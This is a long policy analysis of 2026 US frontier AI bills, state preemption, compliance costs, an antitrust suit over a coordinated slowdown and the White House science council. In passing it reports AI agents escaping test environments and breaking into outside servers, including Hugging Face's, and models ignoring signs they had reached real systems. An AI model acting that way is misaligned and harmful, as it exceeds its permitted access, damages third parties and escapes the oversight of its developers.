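The most detailed House bill began as a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office. A narrower version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), was introduced on 23 July and is pending in committee, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the bill tracker LegiScan.

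The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts the larger developers by size. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, also needs a licensed independent verification organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. Judging adequacy is much harder than checking whether a company followed its own rules.

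The bill gives these assessors a reason to be strict. An assessor can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had found the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't carry out. The accord has nothing comparable for its auditors.

The bill would also have covered the Hugging Face breach, or come close to covering it. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, without California's requirement of death or injury. But the bill's list of definitions doesn't define loss of control, so a company could still argue that a badly sealed test doesn't qualify. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the maximum penalty for failing to comply as $1 million per violation per day, so a report ten days late could cost up to $10 million, compared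 with $1 million in California.

A less obvious flaw is that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If they continue, some dangerous models will take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Commerce would need Congress to change the law to cover them.

Three stronger proposals appeared in November and early December. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before every release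 of an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, even internal use.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue without proving that anyone meant to break in. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and his coauthors consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but they criticize its timing. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months.

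That order of events is better than it sounds, because the emergency power is the biggest gap in current law, and the government can use its existing powers to demand records in the meantime.

| Proposal | Who checks the models | Could the government block a model? | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September | Companies show the commerce secretary that they take reasonable steps | Yes | Overridden |
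| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Licensed independent verifiers | Yes | Kept |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified | Not addressed |
| MONITOR Act, December | Independent verifiers | Yes, by refusing approval | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Kept |

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

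*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is a short policy paper, not a bill. It lists no author, so readers can't tell which lawmakers, if any, support it.

Its main idea is to treat AI models as the government treats nuclear materials and pathogens. Federal agencies would define a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and attach required safeguards to each level. Biology laboratories already work this way, so one handling harmless bacteria needs little more than clean benches, while one handling Ebola needs sealed suits and filtered air. Similarly, a model that can only summarize documents might need almost no safeguards, while one that can break into servers might need an isolated test environment and a person monitoring it. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and would test them against real incidents.

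This would be useful even without the rest of the plan, since the government has struggled all year to say which models it is worried about. But a pathogen's danger changes slowly, while a model can become more dangerous when somebody gives it a new tool, so the agencies would have to say when a developer must reclassify a model.

The paper also proposes permanently stationing federal examiners at the companies building the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. Large banks and nuclear plants already have resident examiners. An examiner who works in the building could hear about an escape the same morning, which would do much to solve the government's problem of learning about incidents. Examiners would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or what chatbots may say.

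Bank supervision can fail even when examiners find problems. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open findings against it, and the Fed's own review concluded that they hadn't acted forcefully enough. The framework says examiners would "identify and address" risks but doesn't say whether they could order a company to stop. Without that power, they might watch an AI developer leave known problems unfixed, as the bank did. Examiners who spend years in one company can also become too friendly with it, so the government would need to rotate them.

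The third part of the plan would require military and intelligence AI contractors to test their models, disclose known risks and report serious incidents. Contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability. The government could impose much of the testing and disclosure through contracts today, but changing the legal protections that shield defense contractors would probably require a new law.

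### Who can override state AI laws

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states add stricter rules, or it can bar them from going further. A president can't override a state law by executive order alone, and the task force can't override one either.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that generally preempts state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but those lawsuits need a basis in existing law. California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois still stand.

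Over the course of 2026, proposals in Congress have come to preserve much more state authority. The June draft would have preempted state regulation for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written. The July bill limited preemption to three functions and left states free to regulate deployment, according to the online analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan's November revision sets a federal floor, and neither MONITOR nor SAFE would preempt stronger state laws.

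The Senate talks took a different approach. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were preparing a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September. It would have imposed a duty of care and let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. By October, a deal still appeared far off.

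Developers make a fair complaint that a company with one model and 50 sets of state rules may spend more on lawyers than on safety. A model used across the country is also a natural subject for national law. Defenders of state laws reply that Congress would be replacing existing laws with a federal standard that is weaker or doesn't exist yet. States can also test different approaches, and Singer and colleagues point out that California's law has already inspired the ones in New York and Illinois.

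State law might fill the gap in federal powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so state officials could gain a power over them that the federal government lacks. A broad federal preemption law would remove that power, so Congress should at least replace it with something equivalent.

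### The new Congress

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). All bills from the outgoing Congress, including H.R. 9925, will die when it ends on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Sweeping preemption is now much less likely. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through an AI bill in the last weeks of the old Congress, but they had not done so by 5 December. From January, a bill that overrides California's law would need support from Democrats, who govern the state.

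Stronger federal rules are more likely than before, but far from certain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if they all agreed. They may not, because they have many competing plans. One, from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, sets out six principles for legislation and executive action (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

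Then Trump would have to sign the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators on top of every Democrat. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as a reason to write light rules that the administration could accept. It might accept a narrow emergency power, since Guthrie already supports a kill switch and Maloy, a Republican, sponsors SAFE. Trump would be much less likely to accept a licensing system like MONITOR's, because his June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

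Congress can also get information without passing a law, because its committees can subpoena documents and testimony for a legitimate legislative purpose. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that there will be many subpoenas. Enforcing one against a company that resists can take months, and no committee can order a developer to switch off a model. But from January, a company that keeps an incident from the task force may have to explain it to a committee chair whom Trump doesn't control. The new Congress will start 40 days before the task force's likely deadline, which is enough time for the first hearings to turn up something that the task force's draft report left out.

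## Responding to risk without stifling innovation

Under its charter, the task force is to improve the response to AI incidents and prevent overregulation. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because a duty to report incidents burdens companies much less, and in different ways, than a duty to get approval before releasing a model.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model in March, and the law requires an examiner's approval before the model can be sold. The developer may have to wait until May to sell it. It has to pay people to write up its tests, even if the examiner finds nothing wrong. Its investors don't know what the examiner will decide. The examiner sees how the model works and may later take a job with a rival. A bigger competitor with 40 compliance lawyers gets through the same process more easily.

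| How a rule can slow innovation | Duty to report incidents | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before release | None directly, because the duty starts after something goes wrong | Certain, and longer if there is a queue |
| Fixed compliance costs | Monitoring, log storage and someone on call; the report itself is cheap | Tests, documents and staff for every model |
| Uncertainty | High if the rule doesn't define an incident or say what happens to companies that report | High until companies learn what examiners accept |
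| Disclosure of secrets | Details of failures and security holes | Access to the model, and perhaps to its safeguards and training methods |
| Advantage to incumbents | Small if small companies can file a short form | Larger, because big companies have the staff and money to wait |

Delay is probably the largest cost for a large developer. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August. If a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10% from that level, each 30 days of delay would cost it about $530 million. A startup loses less in total but may not survive the wait. If it spends $5 million a month and earns $10 million a year, it spends a year's revenue during a two-month delay.

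A reporting duty could become expensive mainly because companies are unsure what it requires. The task force's October demand for "immediate" disclosure did not define an incident, so a cautious company has to pay lawyers to review every odd log entry. A clear definition and a published deadline would lower this cost without weakening the duty.

### The factions inside the administration

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by Political Wire, that Trump wanted a group that would make sure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests come first. On this view, falling behind is a risk, since a rival with better models could also have better cyberweapons. Clayton doesn't say in the remark how much of the lead would be worth giving up for safety.

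Kupor worries that rules will go out of date. In an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), he said the worst thing officials could do was to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that have unintended consequences. The legal website Lawfare has similarly criticized state and federal bills because their definitions of AI may not fit future models.

Kupor has a point, especially about technical detail in statutes. The FRONTIER Act's July text, for example, would have let the Commerce Department raise its computing threshold but never lower it. His argument is weaker against a law that lets an agency update the details, and weaker still against a simple duty such as "tell us within 72 hours if your agent enters somebody else's system." That duty doesn't depend on how anyone builds or trains the agent.

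Sacks objects to having an AI regulator at all. In August, he called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a disadvantage against China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. He also thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" in a few companies. Curi places Emil Michael in the same camp and describes both men as wary of slowing model development and of rules that would reduce competition.

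Sacks's worry about queues is realistic, though it depends on staffing. Suppose an agency has two teams of examiners and each review takes a team 30 days. The agency can finish about 24 reviews a year. If developers submit 36 models, 12 are still waiting at the end of the year, and the next model submitted waits about six months. A third team would prevent the backlog, as would a higher threshold that sends fewer models to review.

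The argument about China is less convincing. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. Since 2023, China has also required companies to register public chatbots with regulators before launch. That requirement shows that a country can review models before release and still have a competitive AI industry. The reviews deal largely with what a chatbot may say, though, so they don't show that China would hold back a model for being good at hacking.

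Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have privately encouraged some oversight, according to Curi. This includes the voluntary reviews of new models, which the Commerce Department manages and has already carried out on top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neither Bessent nor Wiles appears to have publicly set out a detailed position, so it is unclear whether they would support mandatory oversight.

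The division of labor gives skeptics of regulation an advantage. Michael is designing the reporting system and Sacks is leading the risk study, so two of the people most worried about regulation will write much of the first draft. The task force then reports to Wiles and Trump. In September, Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story.

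### The companies that asked for rules

Among the leaders of AI developers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most detailed case for binding rules. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he concedes that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. For this reason, he says, Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois. In his view, legislation written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers.

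He thinks the dangers are now clear enough to justify doing more, and his proposal is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favoritism. Developers would also have to report safety incidents promptly.

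Amodei does not want heavy regulation everywhere. He worries that drug approval, which typically takes seven or eight years, will be too slow for the medicines AI helps to discover. He and Kupor therefore agree that rules can be too slow for the technology, but disagree about whether the delay is justified for frontier models.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said his company welcomes a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements". Consistency could save a company money even if the federal standard were strict. Altman also said companies didn't need to wait for legislation before starting work on safety.

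Some critics of the voluntary approach don't trust the companies to do that work. One antitrust expert, answering a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), wrote that major developers had already proved they lacked the incentive to make AI safe, and recommended regulation before release. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted the government to write standards for much the same reason. These critics can point to the summer's break-ins at companies that often talk about safety.

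Kahn, who edits AI coverage at Fortune, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn accepts that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but thinks the public is better off with food safety laws. The comparison is limited because there is not yet a standard for a safe AI model as settled as the one for a clean kitchen.

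### The capture argument in numbers

Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. The motive is impossible to prove, but a rule that is expensive to follow can keep out small companies even if everyone who supported it was sincere.

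Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $2 million a year, whatever its size:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $65 billion | 0.003% |

The smallest company might have to choose between complying with the rule and hiring eight engineers. The rule would hardly affect the largest company, which would gain if a few small rivals went out of business as a result.

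New York's RAISE Act deals with this by covering only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a rule costs $2 million to comply with, a company earning $10 million pays nothing, and no covered company pays more than about 0.4% of its revenue. Amodei defends Anthropic's proposals the same way. He says many of them exempt companies below some level of revenue or training expenditure, and that they are meant to slow the leading developers while "*advantaging* smaller competitors".

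The threshold is a good answer to the fixed-cost argument, but it leaves several problems:

- Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, reportedly raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product to sell. A company like that could train a very capable model and remain exempt for years.
- Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can afford. For a startup with $10 million in revenue and $2 billion in the bank, a $2 million rule costs 0.1% of its cash. The 20% figure is frightening mainly for companies that could never afford to train a frontier model anyway.
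- A company just below $500 million has a reason to stay there, or to delay recognizing some income until January.
- Large customers may demand the same paperwork from exempt suppliers, so some of the cost reaches small companies regardless.
- The threshold does nothing to stop large companies from helping to write a weak rule.

Open models pose a separate difficulty because an order to reverse a release would work on a company's own servers but not on copies people have already downloaded. An examiner would therefore have reason to be much stricter with an open model. This is the strongest part of the Examiner's criticism, because small companies often build on open models. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but a revenue threshold alone wouldn't do that. Exempting the developers of open models would leave the risk unaddressed, while requiring them to get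 approval could stop them from releasing anything.

All of this applies much less to incident reporting. A two-page form takes a small company a few hours to fill in, and only when something has gone wrong. Someone who thinks Anthropic is trying to capture the regulator can support a reporting duty and oppose a licensing system without contradiction.

### What the evidence on costs shows

There appears to be no public official estimate of what the RAISE Act or California's SB 53 costs a frontier developer. The best evidence comes from related rules, and much of it consists of forecasts made before those rules took effect.

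The closest precedent for the cost of incident reporting is the abandoned 2024 reporting rule under Biden's order. The Commerce Department estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year complying, or about 333 hours each. At $200 an hour, that is roughly $67,000 per company. Nobody was able to check the estimate against real timesheets. It also covered the cost of answering questions, but much of the cost of incident reporting comes from monitoring agents well enough to know what they did.

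In a second estimate, from its 2024 proposal for reports from critical infrastructure, CISA expected industry to spend about $1.4 billion over 11 years. That is about $400 a year for each of some 316,000 organizations. Most of them would never have a serious incident, so the average suggests that a duty to report is cheap for organizations with nothing to report, but it is a poor guide to the cost for a company that does have one.

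The best measured figure is for outside audits, which the accord also calls for. In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, studied listed companies that lost their exemption from having an outside auditor check their internal financial controls. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Companies actually paid these fees, so they are better evidence than a forecast. The office also found that complying with the wider law cost larger companies more in total but burdened smaller ones more, as expected under the capture argument. AI audits could easily cost more because they have no settled method yet.

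The cost of complying with a rule can depend more on its scope than on its subject. In May 2025, California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions. Its staff estimated that the change would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. These figures are also forecasts, but they are comparable because the same agency made both. The European Commission took a similar approach that November, when it proposed simplifying its digital laws, partly by giving companies a single place to report incidents. It expected the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, mostly from changes unrelated to frontier AI.

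Europe has the clearest examples of delayed AI releases. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 after Ireland's privacy regulator objected, and launched a limited version in March 2025. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed EU competition law. Neither delay came from a rule about AI safety or incidents, and the explanations come partly from companies that wanted the laws changed.

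In the United States, the best-documented delays of 2026 were the companies' own decisions. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Neither case measures the effect of regulation, but OpenAI's pause shows that an incident can slow a company down too. A rule that prevented one such incident a year could save a developer more time than it took to comply with.

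The government has published no figures on how long its voluntary reviews took or whether any of them delayed a release. These are the most useful figures missing from the debate, and the Commerce Department almost certainly has them.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, and a funding round in May had valued the company at $965 billion. The law didn't stop investors from putting money into AI, though it might have had a small effect that the boom concealed. SB 53 covers all the leading American developers, so researchers have no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with.

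Comparisons between countries are also weak evidence for the claim, often made by opponents of regulation, that Europe's laws are to blame for its weak AI industry. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain attracted only about a third as much as the United States even though it has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so something else must explain much of the gap.

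Older academic work provides better evidence that rules can deter innovation. In a 2023 paper, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French labor laws that apply to companies with 50 or more employees. They found a sharp drop in innovation among companies just below the threshold and estimated that the rules reduced innovation in the whole economy by about 5%. A 2022 study by Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Both results support Sacks more than Amodei. But both concern broad rules that affected huge numbers of ordinary companies, and a threshold of $500 million avoids that.

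There is moderate evidence that broad rules and audits burden small companies disproportionately, and weak evidence that reporting duties are cheap. There is almost no direct evidence on how pre-release approval would affect frontier AI, because no American developer has had to go through it.

### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Companies could avoid some regulation by solving safety problems together, but antitrust law may hinder them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its own work, but rivals that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

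In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with the models' capabilities. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

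Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to the AP story, they say the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would if they competed, which gives subscribers less for their money.

According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the complaint also cites a July statement signed by senior employees of several AI companies. The signers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

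The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that it isn't enough for rivals to behave alike. Three executives endorsed a rival's essay on the day he published it, which goes further than behaving alike, but the news reports mention no common schedule or limit on what each company would build. They also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult because models kept improving throughout the autumn.

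Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, since a company's lawyers have to consider how an email would look in court. The antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. If OpenAI tells Google how its agent got out of a test environment, the risk is low. Agreeing on minimum standards for test environments is ordinary standard-setting, though the companies would have to avoid standards that shut out a rival. A promise that nobody will release a new model before June is the kind of agreement antitrust law is meant to prevent. The accord commits six companies to regular meetings about standards, so their discussions will often come close to what the law prohibits.

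A good motive is little defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts cites this case as a reason agencies and courts may be unable to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

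Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Others had been working on the same idea. In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argued for a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*), and Gold (2026) reported an attempt to pass an exemption as part of a defense bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

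The administration was hostile to the companies' request. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which is much more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson, who helps lead the task force and whose commission enforces antitrust law, doubted that the companies could really want more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

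If four leading companies slow down and everyone else carries on, their rivals catch up, so the accusation of "moat-digging" isn't quite right. The leaders would instead benefit by spending less on the race while charging subscribers the same price. That is a good reason to refuse a broad exemption, but it has little to do with sharing the details of an escape.

Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether it intends to challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. One expert wanted "prompt (!)" replies. Replies often take months, but during the pandemic in 2020 the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days, so they can respond faster. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust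 Debate* likewise argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act would go further than a letter. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust claims. Officials must attend the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A similar agreement on sharing the details of AI escapes would fit the task force's instruction to use existing authorities. Having officials at the meetings would also address part of the worry about private deals.

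### What would change people's minds

The two sides are closer on incident reporting than their arguments suggest. The task force has demanded reports from AI companies, and Amodei and OpenAI have asked for mandatory reporting, which critics of the voluntary approach also want. People still disagree about whether to put the duty into law, but hardly anyone argues that a company should be free not to report that its agent broke into someone else's servers. The more serious disagreement is over whether the government should be able to stop a model.

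Sacks and Amodei disagree mainly about how much harm a delay would do. Data from the voluntary reviews could settle part of this disagreement. If the Commerce Department reviewed each model within 30 days and no launch was delayed, Sacks's comparison to a DMV would look exaggerated. If reviews regularly took longer, or companies submitted weaker models to get through faster, Amodei would have to explain why a compulsory system covering more models would work better. Evidence that Chinese developers had caught up during American reviews would support Sacks's case much more strongly than his current general warning does.

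Kupor and the critics disagree about whether companies will police themselves. The accord's deadlines will provide some evidence by the end of January. Kupor should reconsider if companies hire auditors who can't see their unreleased models, or if another developer hides an escape for two months. The critics should reconsider if auditors find serious problems and the companies fix them at some cost to themselves, for example by postponing a profitable launch.

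Both sides of the debate over whether rules go out of date can already cite California's law as evidence. Its definition of an incident did not cover the best-known break-in of the law's first year. Kupor sees this as a static rule overtaken by events, while GovAI and others think the threshold was too high. The test of these two explanations is whether a broader definition, such as the federal agencies' "control incident", still works after another year of new models.

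The capture argument depends on who enters the market. It gets weaker if startups keep growing past New York's $500 million threshold and say that compliance was a minor expense, and stronger if they sell to larger companies just before reaching it. Researchers will need several years of data to tell which is happening, and they will have trouble separating the effect of the rules from that of the enormous cost of computing power.

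The task force could collect some of this evidence itself. It could ask the companies that signed the accord how many hours each incident report took, how much their audits cost, and whether any government review delayed a release. It could also ask a few small developers what they would have to give up to do the same.

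## Preparing the final report, and what earlier federal reviews produced

The task force has handed much of its analysis of AI's risks to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside volunteers who advise the White House. According to Gold, the council will examine cyber risks, including those to critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications of AI; and the control and accountability of models. The White House does not appear to have published a date for the study, but the council must finish it well before 12 February 2027 for the task force to use it.

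### What the science advisers have to find out

Officials already know that AI models can find and exploit software flaws. The council could add more by working out which operators can't fix those flaws quickly. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a common pump controller on Monday and the manufacturer releases a fix on Friday. A large utility might install it that weekend, while a small town's waterworks with no security staff might take six months. Estimating the cost of helping the slowest operators would be more useful than listing more systems that AI can hack.

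A dual-use application has both harmless and harmful uses. A model that helps a laboratory design a virus to carry a gene therapy might also help somebody make a dangerous virus spread more easily. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense argues that developers need information about biological threats from the government to build meaningful safeguards, while agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand what those models can do. The council could propose terms for this exchange, but it would need to draft them carefully, because somebody seeking to cause harm could use a precise list of what a model must refuse to explain to decide what to ask it.

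The third area covers the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their own incidents. The council could compare them and ask how often testers wrongly believed that an environment was sealed, how often a model ignored signs that it had reached a real system, and who could have stopped the test. "Accountability" is vaguer. It might mean that a named executive answers for what an agent does, or that a rule determines who pays for the damage.

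### The council's ties to industry

Trump named the council's first 13 members in March 2026. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). At least eight of the 13 lead, have led or invest in companies that sell AI, chips or the computers that AI runs on. Two more run nuclear power companies, one of them a fusion start-up, and data centers need a lot of electricity.

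Taylor (2026) points out in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that the only university scientist on the council is the physicist John Martinis. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists, and most of the members from industry were research directors or chief technology officers rather than chief executives. The White House can appoint up to 24 people, so it could still correct the balance, perhaps starting with biosecurity, since none of the 13 members appears to be a specialist in infectious disease.

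The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), a blog post from a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, criticizes Trump for filling the council with "billionaires, Big Tech, and crypto interests". Industry experience has some value here, because these members know how companies build and run AI systems and can get technical answers quickly.

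The conflict of interest is most serious in the study of control and accountability. Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the September accord, and each has a leader or founder on the council, while OpenAI and Anthropic have neither on it. Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump left out Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Some members therefore have a reason to go easy on their own companies and to be hard on rivals whose break-ins are better known.

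David Sacks, who chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, has a different conflict because he also sits on the task force. He will lead the study and then advise the task force on what to do with it. *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026), published when he reached the 130-day limit on his earlier government post, predicted that the move to the council would take him much further from the center of power, which now looks wrong. Sacks opposes an AI regulator, so readers will reasonably wonder whether a study he led could have recommended one. Publishing the study separately from the task force's report, with any dissents, would help them judge.

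The council has few independent panels to consult for a second opinion. Riddle (2026) reported for NPR, in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, that the administration has dismissed hundreds of outside science advisers since Trump took office. The Commerce Department's testing center could supply technical evidence, but its informal reporting line to the White House has also raised concerns about its independence, according to an AP story carried by PBS News.

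### A date to watch in January

Federal law generally requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes. Notice must normally appear at least 15 days ahead. Committees can close a meeting to discuss classified material, and their working groups can usually meet in private, but the full committee must still approve any advice.

The previous council followed this routine. According to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), the council considered a report on AI in scientific research at a livestreamed meeting on 23 April 2024. The White House announced the finished report six days later, in *PCAST Releases Report on Supercharging Research* (2024). If the present council also takes six days and leaves the task force two weeks to use the study, it needs to meet by about 22 January and announce the meeting by 7 January. If no notice has appeared by mid-January,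 the study is probably late, or the council is preparing it out of public view.

Trump re-established the council in January 2025 but took 14 months to name its members. In a letter that year, Representative Valerie Foushee complained that the council had made no public effort to preserve American leadership in science.

### Jobs, and the people the task force is consulting

The task force is also looking at AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and will pass its findings to the Labor Department. Scott Kupor's consultations are the most relevant to this subject. He told Curi that he would first consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries. Power companies and banks run critical infrastructure, which is his committee's responsibility, and they also employ many people whose work AI may change.

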